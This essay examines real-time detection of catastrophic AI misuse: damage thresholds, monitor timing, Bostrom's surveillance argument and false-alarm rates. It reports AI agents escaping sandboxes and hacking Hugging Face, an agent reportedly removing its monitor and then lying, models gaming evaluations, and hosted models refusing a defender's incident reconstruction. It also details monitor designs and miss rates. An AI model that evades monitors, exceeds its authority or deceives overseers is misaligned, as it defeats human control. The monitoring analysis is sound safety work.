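# Detecting catastrophic AI threats in real time once powerful AI is widely available

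## What real-time detection means and who can do it

Real-time detection of catastrophic AI threats means noticing a dangerous use of AI, or a dangerous action by an AI system, early enough to stop it before it does serious harm. As long as only a few companies can run the most capable systems, they can block or trace much of this activity on their own servers. As more people get comparable systems, less of the use is monitored, and some people argue that someone will then have to detect the worst threats as they unfold.

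How quickly an attack must be detected depends on the threat. Suppose an electricity company collects logs from its computers all day, and an analyst reads them at eight each morning. At ten one evening, an intruder with a stolen password sets an AI agent to work on the company's network. (An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line.) By eleven, the agent has erased the control servers and their backups, and the staff learn of the attack when their screens go dark. The logs are complete and accurate, but the analyst reads them nine hours too late to prevent the damage. Attacks can also move faster than this. SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) describes an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes of first access.

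### The threats, and what counts as catastrophic

The threats at issue are large cyberattacks, biological or chemical attacks, and AI agents that act outside the authority their operators gave them. Published thresholds for "catastrophic" vary widely. A 2026 paper from Harvard Kennedy School's Belfer Center, on how a major AI-enabled terrorist attack might happen, defines it as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Co-author Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, said in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that the group chose these figures because some laws on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) already use them.

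California's SB 53 is such a law. It applies the same figures to a single incident, according to both AGORA's unofficial copy of the text (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. The model must also have given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The Belfer definition covers only terrorism, so it would exclude an agent that did two billion dollars of damage with no terrorist behind it, while the Californian definition could still include it.

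IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that MIT FutureTech, a research group, surveyed 272 experts using a much higher threshold of more than one million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. This threshold requires 20,000 times as many deaths or 100 times the financial losses. The threshold affects how much time there is for detection, because an attack that kills 50 people can be over in minutes, whereas a million deaths would more likely take an epidemic or a long failure of essential services.

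Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model to attack nine Mexican government agencies, compromising some 400 million tax, patient, electoral and other records, according to The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*. It is hard to say whether that amounts to a billion dollars of damage, which is a weakness of any threshold in money. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that a swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*.

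For biological weapons, the main doubt is whether people could turn knowledge into a weapon. A 2025 report by RAND, a US research organisation, found that this would still take specialised expertise and physical laboratory work, according to The Straits Times. On terrorism generally, *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* finds limited evidence that generative AI significantly improves what terrorists can do, and argues that they have historically preferred cheap, reliable tools. However, in Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, a researcher who drew on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, found that the group had used leading AI systems since 2023 to make bombs more lethal and to study failed attacks. The researcher says these uses had not reached the threshold of mass-casualty attacks.

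In October 2026 three US agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) defined an official term for cases where agents exceed their authority, the "SI control incident", where SI stands for super intelligence. The term covers significant uninstructed actions by agents that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to define the scope of a task or ensure human oversight. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* quotes the definition. It has no damage threshold, so an agent could meet it without hurting anyone. In a far more serious example, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days in July 2026. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the hack.

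### Unseen use and unknown ability

A warning that people or agents will use a dangerous capability "before it is noticed" can mean two different things. One is that the company knows what its model can do but misses somebody using it to do harm. The Hugging Face hack began this way. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, so the ability was no surprise, but it had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour in those tests, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*. Harmful use can also be missed even when somebody reads every word of it. For example, one of the skills that Boko Haram members worked on with AI was jumping motorcycles, which looks harmless unless the reader knows that the purpose was to cross defensive trenches.

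The same warning may mean that nobody yet knows the model has the ability. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Even a model that behaves the same in tests and real use may not show everything it can do, because the result depends on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability with better prompts, tools or surrounding software. Casper told the Harvard Gazette about a case in India where people consulted models about making poisons such as ricin. He said the models evidently have some ability, "but we don't know what, maximally solicited, these capabilities really might be."

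Monitoring shows how people are using a model, and testing shows what the model can do. Neither can fully replace the other, because nobody writes a monitoring check for an ability that nobody suspects, and a company that has measured an ability precisely still has to catch the customers who abuse it. A monitor that looks for consequences, such as a login from an odd place or traffic leaving a closed network, can partly make up for gaps in testing because it can catch an attack whose method nobody foresaw.

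### Delays, monitors and the meaning of "real time"

Detection delay is the time from the first observable sign of a threat to the first alarm. Time to harm is the time from that same sign to irreversible harm. Response time is the time from a confirmed alarm to an action that stops the threat. Broadly, the alarm, its confirmation and the response all have to happen within the time to harm. In the hypothetical attack on the electricity company, the first sign was the login at ten o'clock, so the time to harm was an hour at most, but the log review had a detection delay of ten hours.

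OpenAI has released such figures about itself. After the Hugging Face hack, it replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its improved monitors running. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to keep them away from outside systems. Hugging Face was not breached until more than 30 hours later, so responders would have had more than a day to act. But OpenAI ran the reconstruction itself, and Diario TI points out that no independent validation has been published. A replay also cannot show how the agents would have behaved if the monitors had been running at the time.

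A real case followed in September 2026, when a model in training found a way to the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. The time to human review, at most 18 minutes, is separate from the response time, which ends only when somebody cuts the agent off.

Whether an alarm can come before the damage depends partly on where the monitor sits. An inline monitor runs before an output or action takes effect and can block it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes one that OpenAI built for Codex, its coding agent. Codex works mostly inside a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews any step that needs something outside it, such as a network connection, before Codex can take it. In the paper's illustrative snapshot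 of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. Blocking an action in advance removes the detection delay for that action, but every reviewed action has to wait. This kind of review doesn't prevent harm that an agent can do inside the sandbox, or harm from a step that the reviewer approves.

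An after-the-fact monitor reviews records of completed actions and raises an alarm if it finds a problem. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, described a system that reviewed agents' sessions after they ended and passed suspicious ones to people. An agent could finish an attack before such a monitor reviewed the session. By October, OpenAI was checking its most sensitive internal work at the end of each turn and moving towards intervals of no more than 30 minutes, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. OpenAI's stated aim, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), is to let responders intervene before an incident escalates. These checks still happen after the action has run, but they can count as real-time detection if an attack takes days. They are too slow to do so for an attack that steals data in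 four minutes.

The time a defender has to detect a threat in "real time" varies greatly. For a language model's output, it may be milliseconds. The model sends its answer a few words at a time, and nobody can take back a dangerous instruction once the user has read it. A company that wants to screen answers without delaying them has only the brief gap between generating the words and showing them.

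Defenders often have only minutes to detect an intrusion. Security companies measure "breakout time", the time between an attacker's first access to one machine and the move to another. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) gives an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, with the fastest taking 27 seconds. The data are CrowdStrike's own, and the company sells protection against such attacks. Breakout comes before the final harm, but from then on the defender has more than one machine to clean. Some intrusions last much longer, as the Hugging Face hack did.

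Responders usually have days to act in an epidemic. An infected person may carry a virus for days before falling ill, and each round of infection takes days more. An alarm in the first week can therefore still protect most of the people who would otherwise catch the disease, though it comes too late for some of those exposed at the start. A chemical release can kill within minutes, so useful detection has to happen during the preparations, while the attacker is still asking questions or buying ingredients.

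### Who is in a position to see a threat

The model's developer, a hosting company, the target, a supplier of physical materials, and public-health surveillance can each detect signs of a threat, but from different evidence and at different stages.

The developer can see the earliest stage, when there may be only a plan. With a hosted model, which users reach only through a company's servers, the developer can read requests and answers, follow an agent through a long task, and connect the questions that one account asks over weeks. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that with state-of-the-art monitors, there are very few harmful actions that a company cannot detect. He was describing companies that use every available safeguard, and he expects a large incident to come from a poorly safeguarded hosted model or from one outside its developer's control. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability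 Office, which audits federal programmes, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked, according to Homeland Security Newswire. That is evidence about whether models refuse, but it doesn't show whether anyone at the companies noticed the investigators.

A hosting company rents out computers that run other people's models. It knows who pays, how much computing the customer uses and roughly where the network traffic goes, and it can switch the computers off. It may not read the prompts, and without them a harmful job can look like any other heavy workload.

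The target of a cyberattack sees the logins, commands and data transfers on its own network, whichever model the attacker used. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes how Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct its intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. The team first tried commercial hosted models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. It then completed the work with GLM 5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence from outside model providers. Although this reconstruction took place after the event, it shows how much evidence a target can hold, and that a safeguard against attackers can slow a defender down during an incident.

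Suppliers can help detect biological and chemical threats because making these weapons requires physical materials. A company that makes DNA to order, or sells laboratory equipment or toxic chemicals, can notice a suspicious purchase without knowing whether the buyer used an AI model. Suppliers can't detect a pure cyberattack, which involves no such purchases. Public-health surveillance, through hospitals, laboratories and sewage sampling, can detect an outbreak whatever its origin, but only after the pathogen has started infecting people.

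When people access AI through hosted models, each use runs on some company's servers, but each company may see only part of an attacker's plan because the attacker can use different companies' models for different steps. In the Mexican case, the attacker used models from two companies. In another case, according to Entrepreneur, someone allegedly used DeepSeek and other Chinese models to help steal data from tens of thousands of a South Korean bank's customers, and then used Claude Code to look for buyers.

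When AI is widely available through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the developer can't monitor how they are used. Detection then depends on the other observers an attack happens to reach. Training such a model to refuse harmful requests is a weak substitute for monitoring, because users can remove its safeguards. Casper puts the cost of doing so at a few thousand dollars at most, and says a search of Hugging Face finds about 15,000 models that users have already modified to stop them refusing.

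## The argument that wide access makes advance detection necessary

Once AI is widely available, the remaining observers may not see a threat until it is too late. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, argues that some technologies would be so dangerous if widely available that only real-time surveillance of everybody could offer general protection. He was writing about technology in general, and discusses AI as one of several possible dangers and as a tool for surveillance.

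### How the argument runs

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is an imaginary history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that physics turned out this way.

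Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

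The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible, even crimes that more than 99% of the population strongly oppose. Countries also have no reliable way to solve problems that require all of them to cooperate, especially where national security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many act largely out of self-interest, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

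Wide access matters most for what he calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A more destructive technology can qualify even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, so the bomb might not count. If the same team could instead release a disease that kills billions, the disease would count, because one group anywhere could cause the devastation. A bomb that anybody could make in an afternoon would also count, because hundreds of people acting separately might each destroy a city.

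Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise such a world: restricting technological development, changing the range of people's motives, and establishing either extremely effective preventive policing or effective global governance. He thinks the first two can help but aren't enough. Stopping technological development altogether would mean stopping nearly all invention everywhere, which he considers unrealistic and itself a catastrophe. A more modest policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones would give people more time, but it doesn't solve the problem if the defence is permanently much harder to develop than the weapon.

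Changing motives has a small effect on the risk. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would plausibly cut Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a future technology would require one attacker or many thousands. He treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Suppose that 1,000 people are willing to attack, and that the number needed is equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Reducing the number willing to 500 prevents devastation only if the technology needs more than 500 attackers. On a logarithmic scale, the interval from 500 to 1,000 covers about 30% of the last band, or 10% of the whole range, so the risk falls by about 10%. With six bands instead of three, the reduction is about 5%.

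Influencing or screening people works better early on, when only specialists can use the technology. During that period, which might last a few years, laboratories could check job applicants and keep destructive people away from it. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the similar period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability.

Once the knowledge and materials are widely available, the state has to stop people whom punishment doesn't deter before they can carry out an attack. Bostrom concludes that the state would need to monitor its citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction. Whether this could work depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether an observer can tell them apart from behaviour that nobody wants to ban.

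Bostrom illustrates the extreme case with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI software classifies the wearer's movements and surroundings in real time, and suspicious footage goes to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. He estimates that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world GDP if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. He calls the device a "freedom tag" and explains in a note that he chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how people could use such a system.

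Even perfect policing in most countries would not protect the world from a pathogen that can kill billions after a single release anywhere. Bostrom therefore argues that the world also needs global governance. A country that refused to monitor its people, even on constitutional privacy grounds, would put every other country at risk.

A surveillance system on this scale would take many years to build, but there might be only hours or days of warning. In Bostrom's example, a laboratory publishes a paper, and a blogger explains how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. So in some scenarios, the system has to exist before the dangerous technology does. Bostrom considers building it in advance and leaving most of it unused, but concedes that even a system on standby may make oppression more likely.

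### How much the conclusion depends on the hypothesis

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He describes his argument as a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. He writes that its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He leaves out most of the case against surveillance and doesn't judge whether surveillance would be desirable overall.

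He also claims only that surveillance is necessary for a *general* ability to deal with Type-1 technologies, including ones nobody has foreseen. This is partly true by definition, because a pathogen isn't a Type-1 vulnerability if cheap vaccines or protective equipment can keep its damage tolerable. The argument therefore shows what a society would need if its other defences failed, but not whether widely available AI will put any society in that position.

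The scale of harm also matters. Fifteen percent of the world's roughly eight billion people is 1.2 billion, more than a thousand times the death toll in MIT FutureTech's threshold. Someone could accept Bostrom's reasoning about a billion deaths and still reject a freedom tag as a defence against an attack that only just meets California's definition of a catastrophe.

Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that catastrophic capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if governance stays weak. In his view, many technology enthusiasts assume a friendly world without arguing for it. To warn against that confidence, he recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a senior US commander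 in the Second World War, declared as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy's mistake shows that a destructive technology can surprise an expert, but not how likely the next such surprise is, and the strength of Bostrom's argument depends on that probability.

### A worked example

A hypothetical calculation shows why detection must be very reliable when access is wide. Suppose one million people can carry out a catastrophic attack, and one in 100,000 of them is willing to try. That gives ten attempts. If defenders have a 90% chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, the chance of stopping all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. Raising the chance of stopping each attempt to 99% lowers the chance that at least one succeeds to about 10%.

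The table gives the chance of at least one success for other numbers of attempts.

| Attempts | Each stopped with 90% probability | Each stopped with 99% probability | Each stopped with 99.9% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |

Each time the number of attempts grows tenfold, defenders have to cut the share they let through to a tenth of what it was to keep the risk about the same. They also have to stop each attempt after detecting it. If monitors flag 95% of attempts and responders stop 95% of those in time, together they stop only about 90% of all attempts.

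The result is sensitive to its inputs, which are guesses. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the group that punishment can't deter, but he offers no measurement. At one in a million, the same population would produce one attempt, and stopping 90% of attempts would leave a 10% chance of disaster instead of 65%.

It is also doubtful that the attacks would succeed or fail independently. Suppose that all ten attackers use the same method, and that there is a 90% chance that the defenders' monitors can recognise it. The defenders would then stop either all ten attacks or none, with a 10% chance that all ten succeed. The average number of successes would be one, the same as with independent attacks. For a pathogen that needs only one release, the shared method would be better for the defenders, because at least one success would be less likely. For attacks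 that each destroy one city, the average damage would be the same, but the worst case would be far worse.

Attackers may also learn from a failed attempt how it was detected, which would make later attempts harder to stop than the calculation assumes. Bostrom expects a successful attempt to attract imitators, so there would also be more attempts than the calculation assumes.

Reducing the number of attackers can also do much more good than Bostrom's 5–10% suggests. In the same calculation, with five attempts instead of ten, the chance of a success falls from 65% to 41% at the lower stopping rate, and from about 10% to 5% at the higher one. Bostrom's estimate covers technologies that need anywhere from one attacker to a great many. Here a single success is enough and the defenders already stop most attempts, so each attempt that is never made noticeably reduces the remaining risk.

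### How many people would try, and how many could

One objection is that very few people want mass death. Most terrorists have a political or religious aim, and governments can sometimes negotiate with them or deter them. People who want destruction for its own sake are rarer, and they may be less competent and less well connected. Catastrophic attacks have been rare even though some people have wanted to carry them out. It may be that such attacks are harder, would-be attackers are less capable, or existing police and intelligence efforts are more effective than people assume.

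Bostrom replies that a small fraction of a very large population is still a lot of people. He lists possible motives, including ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen. He finds many of the same motives among malicious hackers, though he accepts that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would break into a computer. The historical record can't settle the matter, because it comes from a time when hardly anyone had the means. Terrorists' preference for cheap, reliable tools will stop being reassuring if catastrophic tools become cheap and reliable too.

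Another objection is that ability won't spread evenly. An AI model can explain a laboratory procedure to a million people, but they would still need a laboratory and practical skill. If only 10,000 people were able to attack and one in 100,000 of them were willing, the expected number of attempts would be 0.1, and stopping 90% of attempts would leave about a 1% chance of disaster. This objection is weaker for cyberattacks, where an AI agent can supply much of the skill and the attacker needs no special materials. It also matters less as the weapon becomes more destructive, since one capable and willing group may be enough to cause a disaster.

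### What surveillance could do to a society

Bostrom himself names several dangers of surveillance. A despotic government could use it to protect itself from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to force its views on everyone else. People who know they are being recorded may become guarded and conventional. New ideas often begin as strange or unpopular thoughts that people try out in private, so a society could lose a good deal of free thought even if its government never punished anyone unfairly.

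Governments would also be tempted to abuse the surveillance system, because once they have paid for cameras and analysts to prevent mass murder, they can use them against ordinary crime or peaceful protest at little extra cost. A malicious person who could no longer build a weapon might try to get a job inside the system. A public that trusts the system too much may neglect other defences and be badly prepared when the system misses a threat. Unless the surveillance is global, attackers can work from a country that doesn't take part.

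Bostrom's main reply is that designers could make the system harder to abuse. Several independent bodies might have to agree before anyone could use it, and officials might see only the information they needed for each decision. For instance, police could compare encrypted lists of the phones near several crime scenes and learn only the numbers that appear on all of them. He also suggests that a careful system built in calm times might head off a more dangerous one built in a panic, and that some added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting. He admits that more study is needed on whether such safeguards would work in practice.

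Nielsen is more reluctant to accept total surveillance, but he thinks the design problem deserves serious work. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know about them. He proposes searching for "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. He uses "provably" to mean very strong guarantees, including technical and practical safeguards, because no mathematical proof could cover the whole system. He sees room for improvement because most existing surveillance has little outside oversight. But he offers no design, and the restraint of some companies in peaceful democracies is weak evidence of how a frightened government would behave after a major attack.

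Surveillance could create more attackers. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilisation if they could. He warns of a vicious circle in which more surveillance leads to creeping totalitarianism, which radicalises more people and so seems to justify more surveillance. His main illustration is a fictional character, Ye Wenjie in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He does not estimate how large the effect would be.

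In the worked example, if surveillance raised the stopping rate from 90% to 99%, resentment would have to increase the number of attempts from ten to about 105 to return the country to its original 65% risk. If surveillance raised the rate only to 95%, about 21 attempts would be enough. Resentment could therefore undo a modest improvement in detection much more easily than a large one.

Ćirković defends Bostrom's framework against the charge that it promotes totalitarianism, arguing that the measures Bostrom discusses are in proportion to the threat. He accepts that something like the Panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky world, but he would first try deradicalisation and a map of possible technologies that shows where the dangerous ones lie. He reasons that engineers develop technologies step by step from neighbouring ones, so the path of future development should be at least partly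 predictable. But such a map could itself be dangerous. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can increase risk by producing hazardous information, and Nielsen worries that merely naming a simple recipe for disaster may be almost enough to cause it.

### Whether narrower monitoring is enough

Many of these drawbacks come from watching everybody all the time, and a narrower system could avoid them. Bostrom himself suggests starting with particular fields. Governments could track important biological materials and equipment, require suppliers to check their customers, and run background checks on staff in certain laboratories. They could also restrict DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anybody own a machine. The biologist Kevin Esvelt's plan for pandemics combines detection with ways to delay and defend against an attack.

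Some defences don't depend on identifying an attacker. Better air filters and faster vaccines would help against an outbreak whoever caused it, and rapid technological progress might deliver them sooner. But once invented, these defences still have to be put in place. An attacker may need to use a new weapon only once, while a vaccine or filter has to reach most of the people at risk.

Bostrom objects that every such measure covers only some dangers and may stop working as technology changes. Checks on suppliers are useless if the ingredients are already in every home. Monitoring hosted models has the same weakness, because a determined user can switch to an open-weight model.

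The target of a cyberattack can still check its own logins as they happen, without watching people who never connect to its network. A biological attacker using an open-weight model and ordinary materials might not face any such check before releasing a pathogen. Bostrom's case for watching people directly is strongest for such attacks, if they are that easy and vaccines, filters and outbreak monitoring can't contain them.

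## How fast an alarm must come, and how many will be false

A simple inequality expresses the timing condition for real-time detection. Write D for the detection delay, C for the time needed to confirm the alarm, R for the response time and H for the time to harm. Responders stop the threat in time only if:

D + C + R < H

Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, turned a comparison of this kind into a method for computer security. His condition is P > D + R, where P is how long a barrier delays the attacker, D is the time to detect the attack, and R is the time to respond, including confirmation. His example is a group of robbers outside a jewellery shop. The alarm goes off after one second, and the robbers expect the police two minutes later. If the window offers no protection, they have 121 seconds to steal what they can. If it holds for longer than 121 seconds, the police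 arrive before they get in. Delaying the attacker by a minute therefore helps as much as raising the alarm a minute sooner.

A fast alarm is useless if nobody can respond to it. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) describes a co-pilot who hijacked an Ethiopian Airlines flight in February 2014 and reported the hijacking to ground control himself. The plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. without an escort from the Swiss Air Force, which did not fly before 8 a.m. on weekdays.

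Farhang and Grossklags also looked for real timings in a public database of disclosed data breaches. Of 1,795 incidents involving hacking or malware, only 150 had an exact discovery time. The average was 198 days and the shortest was 10 hours. Only five incidents had an exact time for the data theft. Four of those also had an exact discovery time, and in all four the theft came first, by between three days and about ten months. The sample is tiny and ends in 2016, and a database of breaches largely leaves out attacks that defenders stopped. Long delays still occur, even at AI companies. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, an unreleased OpenAI model wrote instructions that resembled jailbreaks (attempts to override a developer's rules) into its own working summaries on 18 July 2026, and OpenAI discovered this 22 days later.

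### How often to check

An after-the-fact monitor reads new records every s minutes and takes p minutes to process them. If the first sign of a threat is equally likely to appear at any moment between two checks, it waits s/2 minutes on average, and at most s, before the monitor reads it. The average detection delay is therefore s/2 + p minutes, and the longest is s + p.

A hypothetical company checks for threats every 30 minutes. Processing takes 15 minutes, a person needs 3 minutes to confirm the alarm, and responders need 20 minutes to stop the threat. The wait for the next check averages 15 minutes and can reach 30, so the total is 15 + 15 + 3 + 20 = 53 minutes on average and 30 + 15 + 3 + 20 = 68 minutes at worst.

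The company will often fail to stop a threat that takes 60 minutes to do irreversible harm, even though its average total time is shorter than that. Processing, confirmation and response always take 38 minutes, which leaves 22 minutes for the wait until the next check. That wait is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 minutes, so the company stops the threat 22/30 of the time, or about 73%, if the monitor always recognises it. If the monitor recognises only 90% of threats, the share falls to 66%, because the following check comes too late to make up for a miss.

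The table shows how the share changes with the interval between checks, assuming the other 38 minutes stay the same and the monitor recognises every threat.

| Time to harm | Check every 30 minutes | Check every 5 minutes | Check continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 40 minutes | 7% | 40% | 100% |
| 50 minutes | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| 60 minutes | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| 90 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

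Most of these inputs are close to OpenAI's own figures, but the 20-minute response is a guess. OpenAI's monitors took 15 minutes to catch the model that had reached the live internet in September 2026. That was the whole detection delay, so OpenAI did better in that case than the hypothetical company would. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the training run was still under way when the review began, so it could still be stopped.

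More frequent checks can't help against a threat that is faster than the remaining steps. Those steps take the hypothetical company 38 minutes, so however often it checked, it could not stop data theft that begins within four minutes, or an intruder who reaches a second machine in 29 minutes, CrowdStrike's average. It would have to speed up the processing and let software confirm the alarm and cut off access. If that reduced the 38 minutes to two, continuous checks could stop the four-minute theft, but not the fastest intruder in CrowdStrike's data, who needed 27 seconds. A monitor that works after the fact can't stop a user from reading an answer already on the screen, though it may help stop what the user does with it.

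The condition treats harm as all or nothing, but many threats do their damage gradually. If responders cut off a thief halfway through copying a database, they save the other half, and a late alarm in an epidemic can still protect most people.

### What it costs to check before an action runs

An inline monitor avoids this race, but it delays every action it checks and blocks some harmless work by mistake.

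Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor of this kind for the company's coding agent, which can read files and edit the user's own project without a check. Before the agent takes an action that could do more damage, such as running a command on the user's computer, a classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) quickly decides whether to block the action, erring towards blocking. If it decides to block, it examines the same record again and reasons step by step before making a final decision.

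This arrangement saves a lot of time. Suppose a quick check takes one second, a careful one takes ten, and an agent takes 1,000 harmless actions that need checking. Careful checks on all of them would add nearly three hours. On a sample of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick check wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. At that rate, quick checks on every action and careful checks on only the flagged ones would add about 31 minutes.

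The careful check also reduces the share of harmless actions that the system finally blocks, from 8.5% to 0.4%. A wrong block usually causes little disruption, because the agent receives the reason and tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and refers the matter to the user. If every block ended the task, even a 0.4% rate would be a serious nuisance in a job that runs for hours.

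Asking a person to approve each action would be even slower. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with the automatic check than under the previous default. Anthropic is measuring its own product, but a person running several agents at once clearly can't keep up with the approvals.

The full system flagged fewer harmless actions than the quick check alone, but it missed more of the actions it should have caught. Anthropic tested the system on 52 real actions in which its agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick check alone missed 6.6% of them, and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. An action that gets past an inline monitor runs at once, so a company still needs a second way to detect the actions the monitor misses.

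### Why most alarms will be false

Catastrophic misuse is rare, and this makes it hard to detect even with a very good monitor. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is true:

P(threat | alarm) = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose 100 of one billion conversations with a hosted model are dangerous, a base rate of one in ten million. A monitor with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag 90 of the dangerous conversations and about one million harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 11,000 would be true. For half the alarms to be true at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 11 million.

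This often surprises people because they notice the low false-positive rate and forget how many harmless cases it applies to. Psychologists call this mistake the base-rate fallacy, and the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied it to network intrusion detection in 2000. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) repeats his medical example. If one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test has a false-positive rate of 1%, about 100 healthy people test positive for every person who has it.

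The same paper describes a detector its team built for malicious commands, the kind that intruders give to tools already installed on a computer. The detector raised far more false alarms than the team expected, which they later traced to the low base rate. Engineers have the same problem when they search photographs of structures for damage, according to *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024).

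A false-positive rate of 0.1%, or one false alarm per thousand harmless cases, is also hard to reach. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reviewed intrusion detectors that don't rely on a list of known attacks. In Axelsson's time, none had a rate below 0.1%. Two decades later, most detectors based on machine learning were still at about 1%, though a few reached 0.1%. Anthropic's 0.4%, on a different task, is between those two rates.

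The number of dangerous conversations is a guess, and the share of alarms that are true depends on it. If 10,000 of the billion conversations were dangerous instead of 100, about one alarm in 112 would be true. Even then, people would need 50,000 hours to read a million alarms at three minutes each.

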